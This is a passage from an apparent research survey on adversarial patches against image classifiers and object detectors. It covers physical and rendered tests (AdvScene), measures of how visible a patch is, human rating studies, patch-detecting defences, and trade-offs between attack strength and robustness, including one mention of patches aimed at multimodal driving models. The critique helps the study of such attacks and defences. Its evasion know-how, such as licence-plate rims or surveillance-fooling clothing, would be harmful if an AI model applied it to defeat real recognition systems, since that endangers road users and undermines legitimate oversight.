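These baselines were needed because the detector's scores fell with distance even for cut-outs without an effective patch. The trained patches also weakened with distance, but with large jumps between neighbouring distances, so a test at a single distance could have made almost any of them look good or bad. The patches built from areas of uniform colour beat the older patch by Thys and colleagues at most distances and angles, which agrees with the digital results.

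However, using a screen avoids printing, one of the main difficulties of a physical attack. The screen emits its own light, and the team trained their patches without the usual penalty for unprintable colours. The protocol is therefore a good test of distance, angle and camera, but not of the effects of printing.

The team also tested their patches on real people, and the patches failed in most poses that involved turning or moving. They also ran physical tests on other detectors, but left out the results because the patches transferred too poorly.

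### Photographs, simulators and reconstructed places

All the tests described so far required someone to set up a camera. Researchers can also reuse existing photographs or build a virtual scene, but each option has different drawbacks.

*APRICOT* is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in ordinary surroundings. The photographs capture the effects of real ink, light and camera noise. But each one records only one distance, angle and background, so it cannot show whether the same patch would have worked from a slightly different position.

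*REAP*, a benchmark from 2023, uses photographs of 14,651 real road signs. A computer inserts a patch into each photograph and adjusts its shape and brightness to fit the sign, which makes it easy to try a new patch on thousands of signs. Yuan and Zhang group *REAP* with real photographs, but their appendix says that it inserts patches digitally. Because the patches are never printed or photographed, this report treats *REAP* as a transformation test, though one with unusually realistic transformations.

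Driving simulators such as CARLA let testers move the camera freely, change the weather or traffic, and repeat a run exactly, without endangering anyone. But people designed the roads, textures and signs by hand, so a result may not apply to any particular real street.

Yuan and Zhang built AdvScene, published in May 2026, to combine a real place with a movable camera. It works in four steps:

1. Photograph a place from many sides without a patch, and build a three-dimensional model from the pictures.
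2. Choose one picture, the anchor view, and make a patch for it with an existing attack method.
3. Insert the patch into the three-dimensional model.
4. Render the model from other viewpoints and run the recognition model on each picture.

The three-dimensional model uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Inserting the patch is the hard step, because only the anchor view shows what the patch should look like. A patch floating in front of a sign could match that view perfectly but appear to slide off the sign when the camera moves.

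To prevent this, AdvScene fits a flat plane to the visible surface, places new blobs on it and limits how far they can move. It also recolours some of the existing blobs. It compares the result with the attacked picture inside the patch, and with the original scene everywhere else. AdvScene uses additional clean pictures from other angles to help remove colour that leaks beyond the patch.

The output is an operational envelope. If θ stands for one set of viewing conditions, Θ for all the conditions under study, and S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the envelope is

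E = { θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1 }

In this study θ has nine parts, including the camera's distance, height, direction and zoom. The researchers varied one part at a time and kept the others at their values in the anchor view. They used 91 values for each part and three noisy versions of every value, which gives 2,457 pictures per scene. These pictures show what happens when the camera backs away or moves to the side, but little about what happens when it does both.

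Yuan and Zhang applied this method to 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 street scenes from Waymo. The attack worked best near the anchor view and usually weakened as the camera moved away, although random geometric changes in training widened the range of views where it worked. Rotating the camera like a steering wheel had less effect than other movements. Lennon and colleagues, however, found sharp losses when they rotated the patch alone. The results may differ because rotating the camera turns the sign and the patch together.

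The street scenes had lopsided envelopes because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. Moving the camera one way gives a better view of the sign, while moving it the other way makes the sign look more slanted. The two detectors in the study, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also failed under different conditions in the same scenes, so two models that fail equally often at the anchor view may pose very different risks along the rest of the road.

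### Checking the rendered scenes against printed patches

A reconstructed scene is useful only if patches behave in it as they do in reality. Yuan and Zhang checked this in seven scenes, each with one main object. The objects were three road signs, a laptop, a binder, an envelope and a book. They made a targeted patch for each scene, printed it, attached it to the object and photographed it from many positions. The scenes averaged about 305 images each.

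For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the AdvScene model from the same point. For comparison, they also made a flat overlay by reshaping the two-dimensional patch to suit the view and pasting it onto a clean rendering. They then ran a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, on all three versions. The table gives the attack success rate for each.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
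|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
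| All images | all angles | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

AdvScene's overall rate is within 0.7 points of the printed result, which the paper reports as 99.30% consistency. The flat overlay's rate is 6.5 points too high, or 93.54% consistent. Both methods look accurate if judged by the bottom row alone.

The errors in the other rows are much larger and partly cancel out. The overlay underestimates the printed patch's success rate in six of the eight rows, but overestimates it by so much in the other two that its overall rate is too high. In close, steep views, it predicts success in 59.85% of images, while the real rate is 0.19%. If each row counts equally, the overlay's average error is 19 percentage points and AdvScene's is about 6.

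AdvScene's largest errors come at 3 metres and beyond, where it overestimates the printed patch by 17 points in nearly frontal views and 15 in more slanted ones. The overlay underestimates it there by 11 and 12 points. Yuan and Zhang attribute AdvScene's errors to the small number of pixels on a distant object, which makes flaws in the reconstruction matter more, so they base their main conclusions on near and medium distances. This is a serious restriction for road signs, which drivers and cars need to recognise from much farther away than 3 metres.

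They attribute the overlay's failure to the fact that it keeps the patch facing the viewer. This explanation fits the close, steep views but not the steep views from 1 to 3 metres, where the printed patch succeeded in 66.89% of images, more often than from the front, and the overlay's prediction was too low. The rows may contain different mixtures of the seven objects, so some of the differences between rows may come from the objects rather than the angle.

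The consistency score compares only overall success rates, so it also does not show whether the printed and rendered patches succeed in the same scenes. If a printed patch worked in 45 of 100 photographs and its rendered version worked only in the renderings of 45 others, the score would be perfect. Each photograph had a matching rendering, so the researchers could have counted how often the patch had the same result in both.

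The test also covered only targeted attacks on one classifier. Yuan and Zhang then used AdvScene to measure how often patches make detectors miss an object, which matters more for a car, but they did not check those results against printed patches. The close agreement in this test does not directly validate the detector results, because a rendering error too small to change the classifier's answer could still push a detector's score across its cut-off.

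## What it means for a patch to be visible

Researchers call patches "stealthy", "inconspicuous" or "invisible", but these words can refer to at least five different properties, each with its own observer and measure.

| Property | Observer | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Small area | none, a calculation is enough | share of the image or object covered |
| Small pixel change | none, a calculation is enough | L2 or L∞ distance from the original image |
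| Natural appearance | a person who looks at the image | human ratings, or a similarity score in their place |
| No suspicion | a person on the spot, such as a guard or a driver | share of people who notice the patch and react |
| Escape from software | a program that looks for patches | share of patches the program finds |

Ranking patches by area can give the opposite order from ranking them by how noticeable they are. Suppose a 500 by 500 pixel photograph shows a person beside a grey wall. A 10 by 10 pixel square of black and pink on the wall covers 0.04% of the image, yet it stands out. A large floral print on the person's shirt covers 8% but may pass as ordinary clothing.

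A patch can also be easy to see without seeming suspicious. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes the patch by Brown and colleagues as "visually visible, but arguably inconspicuous". *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) mentions patches that avoid suspicion by imitating QR codes, which are stark black and white but which few people would question on a poster.

### Measuring the change in pixels

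Area is the simplest measure of a patch's visibility, but when it is given as a percentage, it should be clear what the percentage is of. A patch that covers 20% of a person may cover only 1% of the photograph.

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the four-pixel strip from earlier, the patch changed the third pixel from 0.7 to 0.0 and the fourth from 0.6 to 1.0. The L∞ distance is 0.7, and the L2 distance is √(0.49 + 0.16), or about 0.81.

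Neither distance takes account of how the changed pixels are arranged. The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to do so by comparing the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. Without the small constants that prevent division by zero, the formula is

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is the average pixel value of each image, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which shows whether the two images get lighter and darker in the same places. Identical images score 1. Here are three small changes to the strip 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6:

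| Changed strip | Pixels changed | L∞ | L2 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 (all brighter) | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 (neighbours swapped) | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 (one pixel brighter) | 25% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The single brighter pixel is the smallest change by area and L2, but the largest by L∞. The other two changes have identical distances, although one keeps the pattern and the other breaks it up.

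Measures of visibility disagree in a similar way on real attacks. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, restricted faint changes to a central region of each of 50 photographs. For one attack method, using the smallest region lowered the average change over the whole image by 60% but more than doubled the gap between the highest and lowest values of the added noise. They conclude that localised noise is harder to perceive. The lower average supports this conclusion, but the larger gap does not, and they did not test whether viewers could see the noise.

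The score for a whole image can also be high even when the patch is obvious. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) calculated SSIM for both the whole image and the patched region. When they attacked the classifier ResNet-50 with Brown and colleagues' method, the average SSIM was 0.82 for the whole image and 0.01 inside the patch. The patch had almost nothing in common with what it replaced, but it covered only 14% of the image, and the rest was unchanged.

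A patch's distance from the original photograph shows how much the patch changed, while its distance from a harmless picture shows how well it is disguised. Brown and colleagues used the second distance when they made a patch resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) measures the L2 distance between a patch and a picture of a red camellia. It requires a disguise to look natural and describable without resembling the attack's target class. But the researchers chose the camellia because its colour and structure resemble a stop sign, which made the attack stronger. A low L2 distance from the camellia therefore does not guarantee a good disguise by the paper's own definition.

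Faint changes are mainly an option for digital attacks. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) goes too far in ruling them out in the physical world, since Kurakin and colleagues fooled a classifier with printed photographs that contained faint changes. But they printed the whole picture, whereas someone who adds a sticker to a real street sign has to make a pattern that a camera can pick up.

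### Camouflage and brightness

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) measured stealth by style distance instead of pixel distance. Style distance compares the colours and textures that a neural network extracts from the altered image with those it extracts from a reference picture. A large change can therefore count as well hidden if it looks like a stain or snow on a sign.

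Participants on a crowdsourcing site also judged whether altered images were "natural and realistic". The 130 participants saw the images one at a time and made 1,953 judgements in all.

| Type of attack | Judged natural |
|---|---|
| Patch made with the method of Brown and colleagues | 19.0% |
| Faint change, at most 16 steps out of 255 per pixel value | 77.3% |
| Adversarial camouflage | 80.7% |

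Both other attacks looked far more natural than the plain patch. The 3.4-point gap between them is too small to count, because each figure has a margin of about 1.5 points, and Duan and colleagues claim only that the two are equally stealthy. They did not include unaltered photographs, so there is no way to tell from the study how close 80.7% is to an ordinary picture's score. The study also covered only digital images, and the researchers judged the printed versions themselves.

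Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, argued that vivid colours make patches conspicuous and measured visibility by the mean squared difference from an all-white patch. The idea comes from printing, where white means no ink. But by this measure, a blank white patch gets the best possible score even on a black wall. With colour values from 0 to 1, pure yellow scores 0.33 and a dark grey of 0.3 scores 0.49, so the yellow patch counts as less visible.

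Shao partly addressed this by shifting the patch's average colour towards that of its surroundings. But the claim that people notice these patches less rests on example pictures, not viewer ratings. Shao also concedes that the patches were more conspicuous in print than on screen.

### What happens when researchers ask people

Such untested claims were common. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that called their attack natural or stealthy. Eleven of these included no experiment to support the claim, and only five asked people to judge it.

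The team then ran a larger study with 2,688 simulated images of cars. Some cars were plain, some had ordinary decorative paint, and the rest carried one of five published attacks. The 126 participants looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Plain cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural attack averaged 2.77. Adversarial camouflage was among the attacks that scored lower. The images differ too much from the earlier ones for a direct comparison, but the plain cars provide the baseline that the 2020 study lacked.

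The ratings also depended on the view. One attack looked more natural than adversarial camouflage overall but less natural from 10 metres away. Changing the viewing conditions alone improved naturalness by up to 35%. A study that shows each attack from only one position could therefore produce the wrong ranking, just as a physical test at a single distance can.

Li and colleagues also checked whether similarity scores could replace human raters. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SSIM and 0.11 for LPIPS, a popular score that compares how a trained neural network represents two images. Li and colleagues advise against using either score to judge the naturalness of physical attacks.

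*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) shows one reason the scores fail. Its attack makes a road sign look weathered, and the paper uses similarity to the clean sign, measured by SSIM, as a stand-in for realism. But a sign with real rust and cracks would also differ from a clean one, so SSIM measures how much damage there is, not whether it looks real.

In a better test from the same work, 32 people rated the realism of road signs from 1 to 5 without knowing which were attacks. Real signs averaged 4.17, the weathered ones 3.66, signs with a laser beam 2.17, and signs with an artificial shadow 1.66. The researchers describe the weathered signs as closely matching real ones, but the half-point gap is noticeable, although much smaller than the gaps for the other two attacks.

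*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) uses a pass mark instead of an average. A patch counts as realistic if at least 8 of 10 people judge that it blends naturally into the scene. With so few judges, the result depends partly on chance. A patch that 70% of all viewers would accept still has about a 38% chance of passing.

The exact question viewers are asked can matter even more. Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people with a background in machine learning an altered image next to the original. Participants could pick one image as altered, or say that both looked clean or both looked altered. They correctly picked out faint changes in a square patch 94.5% of the time. In 2020, crowd workers had called changes with the same limit, 16 steps out of 255, natural 77.3% of the time. The images and viewers were different, but a change is also much easier to find next to the original, which a passer-by never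 has.

In the same study, people picked out Dutta and Zhang's own patches only 4.2% of the time, although these also covered 14% of the image. The figure is low partly because people could answer "both look clean". If they had been forced to choose between the two images, someone who saw no difference would still have been right half the time. The result is strong evidence that the patches were hard to see on a screen, but it does not apply to printed patches. For their printed tests, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker, which people could presumably see.

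As recently as August 2026, *AdvTiles*, by Wang, Long and colleagues, described its camouflage pattern for a T-shirt and trousers as natural-looking, but the main paper gives no human ratings of appearance for either the outfit or the ordinary camouflage clothing it was compared with. The ordinary clothing had almost no effect on the detector, which shows that the effect depends on the particular pattern.

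### Software that looks for patches

Some defences search an image for a patch and remove or repair it before the recognition model runs. The natural score for stealth against them is the hit rate, the share of patched images in which the defence finds the patch. The hit rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a defence that flags every image has a hit rate of 100%.

Dutta and Zhang instead measured how often an attack on ResNet-50 still produced the label "toaster" after a defence had processed the image. This rate also includes cases where the defence found the patch but repaired the image badly. They tested six defences, and three appear here alongside the results from their human study.

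| Patch | Picked out by people | Success against Jujutsu | Success against SAC | Success against DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | not tested | 0.0% | 2.7% | 35.5% |
| LaVAN | not tested | 0.3% | 3.8% | 53.2% |
| Faint change in a square | 94.5% | 95.1% | 11.6% | 95.7% |
| Dutta and Zhang | 4.2% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |

People nearly always spotted the faint change, but the Jujutsu and DIFFender defences barely reduced the attack's success rate from the 97.8% it reached with no defence. SAC, another defence, stopped most of these attacks. A claim that a patch "escapes detection" therefore means little unless the tester names the detector.

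Several defences assume that a patch has the most influence on the recognition model's output, so they look for the most influential spot in the image. Dutta and Zhang found that this spot lay outside their patches in 54% to 81% of images, depending on the model, and they take this as evidence of stealth. The patch covered 14% of the image, so a random spot would lie outside it 86% of the time. The most influential spot therefore fell on the patch more often than chance would predict, though not often enough to locate the patch reliably.

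### Whether visibility should count

Brown and colleagues argued in 2017 that attackers may not need to hide their patches, because many systems process images without a person checking each one. People who do notice a patch may not understand its purpose and may "view it as a form of art".

The first argument is convincing for an automatic filter on uploaded images, where nobody may look at the file. It is weaker for a sticker on a road sign, because drivers, police officers and road crews pass the sign even if nobody checks the camera's pictures. The second argument is a prediction about how people behave, which Brown and colleagues did not test.

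Critics such as Li and colleagues reply that humans can easily identify and remove conspicuous attacks. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives the example of someone remarking, "You're wearing a strange T-shirt." But the camera would still miss the wearer after such a remark. The rating studies do not settle the matter either, because their participants were judging images. Measuring suspicion would require recording whether people who are not expecting an attack notice the patch and do anything about it.

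Until someone runs such a test, visibility should count against a patch only when an observer, such as a guard, a court or a patch detector, could respond to it. Two cases from 2026 show how much that observer matters.

The first is a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert with a loud, colourful pattern. Weckert (2026), in *Digital Camouflage*, describes the wearer as "present to every human eye, absent to the model". The shirt covers a large area and changes many pixels. Weckert wants people to see it, as a public signal that not everyone consents to being read by machines, so a low visibility score would count as a failure.

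The shirt fits Brown and colleagues' argument almost literally, because it is a work of art. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* compares it to an unconventional Hawaiian shirt, which few people would find alarming. Neither source reports how passers-by reacted, and anyone who has seen the press photographs could recognise the pattern. The claim that the wearer is invisible to machines is also limited, since Weckert tested the shirt on the YOLO family of detectors and makes no claim about any government system.

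The second case is a printed border around a car's licence plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, designed it to confuse one open-source plate reader, and in physical tests it cut correct readings by about half. They used Texas law as their standard for acceptable visibility. They argue that the state prohibits coverings and stickers that interfere with reading a plate, and that courts have objected to plate frames only when the frames cover the text. Their border leaves the whole plate uncovered, so they consider it legal.

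This is the researchers' reading of the law in one state. The cases they cite concern plate frames, and a court could rule differently on a pattern designed to defeat a plate reader.

The border's odd appearance also has no bearing on the legal test. Kalidasu and Ganapathy admit that the border looks very unnatural to the human eye, and suggest that this could help defenders detect such attacks. They contrast it with attacks that imitate splashes of mud on the plate itself, which are illegal but may be hard for a police officer to tell from real dirt. An officer would notice the border at once but, if the researchers are right about the law, could not object to it.

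## What robustness and low visibility cost in attack strength

An attacker who wants a patch to look harmless has to rule out some patterns that would fool the model. The best remaining pattern may be as strong as the best one overall, but no stronger. A patch that has to work from many angles is usually weaker too, for a slightly different reason.

### One pattern for every view

Let s(p, t) be the success rate of pattern p in view t, and let the patch budget fix which patterns the attacker may use. Then

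max over p of E_t[s(p, t)] ≤ E_t[max over p of s(p, t)]

On the left, the attacker uses one pattern in every view, while on the right the attacker chooses a new pattern for each view. No pattern does better in a view than the best pattern for that view, so even the pattern with the highest average over all views can't exceed the average of those best results.

Suppose there are two equally likely views and three possible patterns:

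| | View 1 | View 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pattern B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Pattern C | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Best pattern for each view | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best single patch scores 60%, while patterns chosen for each view score 100%, so robustness costs 40 points.

The two sides are equal only when one pattern is the best available in every view, or in all but a negligible share of a continuous range of views. A pattern that works equally well in every view may not meet this condition. For example, a patch of concentric rings looks the same at every rotation, so its success rate doesn't depend on the angle, but at each angle some other pattern might do better.

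A larger patch can recover the lost success. If patterns A and B still work side by side, a patch with twice the area can hold both and succeed in both views.

Lennon and colleagues turned patches like a steering wheel, and their results give a rough idea of how much attack strength patches lose in practice when they must be robust to rotation. An attacker who knew the angle in advance could turn an upright patch back by the same amount and keep its success rate of nearly 100% for the easy target classes. The best single patches averaged 81% over the full circle, about 19 points lower, though a better search might find a stronger patch and reduce that loss.

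The inequality applies to the best possible patterns, which real searches rarely find. That is why the attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues could do slightly better against one detector on unaltered images with expectation over transformation (EOT) than without it. Both sides of the inequality also average over the same views, whereas an unaltered-image test uses only one. If that view is unusually hard, perhaps because the sign is far away, a robust patch's average score over all views can be higher than any patch's score in the test.

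### A patch of 2%, 10% or 35% of the image

A common way to measure the tradeoff between robustness and attack strength is to compare patch sizes. Karmon and colleagues fooled a classifier with patches that covered about 2% of the image. They interpret Brown and colleagues' results as showing that a robust patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of conditions, and a disguised one about 35%. If the patches were square, their sides would be 14%, 32% and 59% as long as the image's side.

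It is tempting to conclude that robustness multiplies the necessary area by five and disguise by another three and a half. But the 2% and 10% patches differ in many other ways:

| | Karmon and colleagues, single image | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Inception v3 | five ImageNet classifiers |
| Photographs | the one used to make the patch | random test photographs |
| Position | fixed, near a corner | random, sometimes over the object |
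| Rotation and size in training | fixed | random |
| Pixel values | any number | a picture that can be printed |
| Target class | chosen at random | toaster |
| Success | target class ranks first in 91% of trials, or reaches 90% probability in 79% | classifier reports "toaster" in about 90% of trials |

Some of these differences favour the smaller patch, especially the use of pixel values that no image file can store. Random placement may favour the larger one, since a patch that lands on the object also hides part of it.

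Karmon and colleagues' other experiment allows a fairer comparison because it kept the patch size at 2% and used the same classifier. With unrestricted pixel values, patches made for many photographs and positions ranked the target class first almost as often as the single-image patches, though with less confidence. With valid pixel values, they ranked it first in 74.1% of trials. A patch therefore doesn't need to cover 10% of the image just to work in new photographs and positions. The larger area may be needed for rotation, changes of size, valid pixel values and the last 16 points of success, but these results don't show how much of the extra area each requires.

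Brown and colleagues make a similar comparison with an earlier attack, which fooled a classifier on most images of 32 by 32 pixels by changing a single pixel, about 0.1% of the area. They explain that their own patches are larger because they must produce a chosen label on an unfamiliar classifier, in any image, at any position and under all the transformations. This is a reasonable explanation for the whole difference, but it covers transfer and universality as well as robustness.

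Their printed patch also had to be larger to work on an unfamiliar system. It had some effect on a commercial recognition app, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They hadn't adjusted its colours for printing, which may partly explain the extra size.

The increase in patch area from 10% to 35% of the picture is easier to interpret, because both figures come from the same study. But the tie-dye patch was also shaped like a peace sign, so some of the extra area may be due to the shape and not the colours. The disguise also may not make the patch less noticeable, since a tie-dye peace sign over a third of the picture could easily attract more attention than a garish sticker over a tenth.

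### Changing only the training

Yuan and Zhang ran a controlled experiment with AdvScene, their system for rendering a patch from many viewpoints in a reconstructed place. They made each patch for one view of an everyday object, to make the model predict a chosen wrong label. They kept the scenes, the model and the test the same, and compared four amounts of random variation in the patch's training.

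| Variation in training | Versions per step | Rotation either way | Shift | Size | Success away from the original view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | none | none | fixed | almost none |
| Weak | 4 | up to 5° | up to 3 pixels | 95% to 105% | slightly better |
| Strong | 8 | up to 20° | up to 12 pixels | 70% to 125% | much better, over a wider range |
| Very strong | 16 | up to 30° | up to 18 pixels | 60% to 140% | little or no further gain |

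The stronger settings also varied colour, blur and compression more widely. Yuan and Zhang say that training has to cover roughly the changes the camera will produce, and that going far beyond them adds little.

The final gain may be small because a wider range forces a pattern to compromise over more views, as in the inequality. In some views, the patch may also look too narrow or too small for any pattern to work. The number of versions per step doubled along with the range, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of wider variation from that of a larger sample.

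The near-total failure without EOT may also exaggerate the effect of moving the camera. The rendered patch never matches the original pixels exactly, and a pattern made for one exact image can fail after a very small change. A printed patch wouldn't match them exactly either, so the result is still relevant to physical attacks.

Yuan and Zhang then trained patches with one kind of variation at a time. Patches trained only with geometric changes, such as rotation, scaling and perspective, did almost as well as those trained with the full mixture when the camera moved to the side, but the full mixture worked over a somewhat wider range of distances. Patches trained only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera resolution, had success rates close to zero in most views.

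But the test consisted mainly of geometric changes, with no new lighting or printing. When Tae and Lee tested patches on compressed images, including compression in the training did help. Training probably helps most when it covers the changes in the test.

Larger patches generally succeeded more often in AdvScene, but patches of every size were less effective at unfavourable distances and steep angles, which were the main causes of failure. Round and square patches worked under similar conditions.

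Patches that were robust to new views of one scene didn't transfer well to other scenes. When the researchers put a patch made for one object, such as a book, on the same kind of object in other scenes, its success rate fell almost to the rate without a patch. Brown and colleagues' patches had to work across photographs as well as views, which is another reason not to attribute all of their extra area to robustness.

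### Which kind of visibility costs strength

Yuan and Zhang also tested a penalty on the L2 size of the pixel changes. The success curves for no, low, medium and high penalties largely overlapped. They conclude that an attacker can limit the size of the changes without substantially shrinking the operational envelope.

This differs from the result for the disguised patch, which needed far more area, but the two experiments restricted different things. The AdvScene penalty discourages large changes without requiring the patch to resemble anything, whereas the disguise pulls every part of the patch towards one chosen picture. The features that fool the model may not fit that picture.

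A penalty is also weaker than a limit, because the search can still make a large change wherever the gain in attack strength outweighs the penalty. The overlapping curves don't show how much smaller the changes became. If even the high penalty shrank them only slightly, its small effect on success would be unsurprising.

*PhysPatch* (2025), which attacks driving systems built on models that take both images and text, instead tested strict limits on pixel changes of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Attack success rose with the limit, and also as the patch grew from 90 by 90 to 150 by 150 pixels. Both changes reduced image quality, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. *PhysPatch* uses a limit of 16 as a compromise.

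These patches had to fool commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which is harder than attacking a model whose workings the attacker knows. A tight limit may reduce an attack's success more when the attack barely works without it.

Fendley and colleagues tried another way to make patches less conspicuous, by making them partly transparent. They used the usual formula for inserting a patch but let the mask take values between 0 and 1. In the four-pixel strip from earlier, a mask of 0.5 over the last two pixels keeps half of their original brightness, giving 0.9, 0.8, 0.35, 0.8 instead of the 0.9, 0.8, 0.0, 1.0 from an opaque patch.

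The search adjusted the pattern and the mask together and penalized opacity. It first put most weight on transparency, then reduced that weight so the attack could become stronger. Fendley and colleagues compared each result with a smaller, fully opaque patch of the same "obtrusiveness", their name for average opacity.

Their formula divides the total opacity by the patch's own area, which would give every opaque patch a score of 1 whatever its size. The comparison makes sense only if opacity is averaged over the same area for both patches, such as the whole image. A half-transparent patch covering 20% of the image then gets the same score as an opaque one covering 10%.

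When the patches were equally obtrusive, the larger, partly transparent ones succeeded more often than the opaque ones for easy, medium and hard target classes. The researchers trained the partly transparent patches for 1,200 steps and the opaque ones for 500, reasoning that the opaque ones had stopped improving by then. They kept every patch upright, so the experiment doesn't show whether transparency weakens a patch that has to work when rotated.

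Whether the transparent patch is less visible depends on the measure. The half-transparent patch above has twice the area of the opaque one. If both patterns differ equally from the background, it changes each pixel by half as much, and its L2 distance is about 29% lower. A viewer might overlook the transparent patch because it is faint, or notice it first because it is so large. Fendley and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tied their measure to human perception.

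Of these forms of visibility, area has the clearest effect on attack strength, since making a patch smaller weakened it in every one of these experiments that varied size. Making a patch resemble a chosen picture can also weaken it considerably. Limiting how much each pixel changes may weaken the attack only a little if the patch can be large. In AdvScene, keeping to printable colours made almost no difference, and a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels slightly strengthened the attack at some distances.

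The patches by Dutta and Zhang show that, in an unaltered-image test, a patch can be made hard for people to see with almost no loss of attack strength. In their printed tests, however, they used untargeted attacks, which are easier, and started from a visible sticker. A faint pattern that works in one exact file may have little strength to spare when it is printed and photographed.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* reports that realistic patches are usually somewhat less successful. But its comparison groups them with attacks on models whose workings the attacker doesn't know. That lack of knowledge could lower success by itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

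### An attack that enlarges its own patch

The June 2026 attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues makes the trade-off between strength and area easier to see. It uses only the detector's scores to search for a good position and pattern, and enlarges the patch when the search stops making progress. The researchers report the share of unaltered images on which the attack has succeeded by each patch size.

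| Patch side | Share of the image | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 0.9% | 20–30% | 50–60% | not stated |
| 80 pixels | 3.7% | 43–50% | 70–80% | 40–42% |
| 160 pixels | 14.8% | 65–70% | 86–87% | about 60% |

The ranges cover several versions of the attack. Enlarging the patch from 80 to 160 pixels per side quadruples its area but adds only about 20 points on YOLOv5 and less on Faster R-CNN. A single average area would hide the difference between the many images that need only a small patch and those where even a large one fails.

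The growing patch's results are cumulative, so an image that needed only a 40-pixel patch also counts as a success at 160 pixels. An attack that starts at 160 pixels has no earlier attempts at smaller sizes. On Faster R-CNN, the growing patch succeeded on 89.7% of images and the fixed 160-pixel patch on 79.6%. To interpret a success curve, a reader therefore needs to know whether it describes a growing patch or a new patch made at each size.

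The researchers also combine area with search effort in a single cost, J, where lower is better:

J = median number of detector queries × median share of the image covered

Their comparison on YOLOv5 shows the weakness of this score:

| Patch | Success | Median area | Median queries | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 77.5% | 8.32% | 49 | 4.08 |
| Fixed at 160 pixels | 71.1% | 14.79% | 6 | 0.89 |
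| Fixed at 80 pixels | 48.2% | 3.70% | 20 | 0.74 |

The formula for J doesn't include success rate, so a patch that fails on more than half of the images has the best J. On YOLOS, the growing patch has the highest success rate and the worst J. The paper's query counts also conflict. Another table gives a median of 1,079 queries for the growing patch on YOLOv5, which would make J about 90, but the paper lists 6.8.

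A version that favored low-visibility patches succeeded about as often as the basic attack, but the results include no measure of how visible its patches were. In the same table, the EOT version needed about 47% more queries on YOLOv5 and 41% more on Faster R-CNN, but no more on YOLOS. EOT may therefore lengthen the search even when the success rate stays the same.

A small test with a printed patch also shows why the success criterion has to stay fixed. The researchers photographed bottles with the patch under four conditions. YOLOv5's top prediction was a chair in one and a TV monitor in another, but in the other two it was still a bottle, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81 and a badly placed box. The criterion for the digital tests would require the bottle's score to fall to 0.10 or lower, so at least two of the four would count as failures.

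### Curves and frontiers

The trade-off is clearest in a plot of attack success against patch area, with one curve for unaltered images and another for each stated set of transformations. Each patch size also needs its own plain patch as a control.

Suppose a patch covering 5% of the image succeeds on 80% of unaltered images and in 50% of tests with rotations of up to 20 degrees. If a patch must cover 12% of the image to reach 80% under rotation, then requiring robustness lowers success by 30 percentage points at a fixed size, or increases the area needed by 7 percentage points at a fixed success rate. The comparison of 2%, 10% and 35% is an attempt to estimate this increase in area, but it uses curves that different researchers produced under different conditions.

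Visibility adds another quantity, which calls for a Pareto frontier. A patch is on the frontier if no other patch in the comparison does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Here are four invented patches, all with the same area and the same transformations:

| Patch | Success | Viewers who don't notice it | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | yes |
| B | 10% | 90% | yes |
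| C | 45% | 45% | yes |
| D | 40% | 40% | no, C is better on both |

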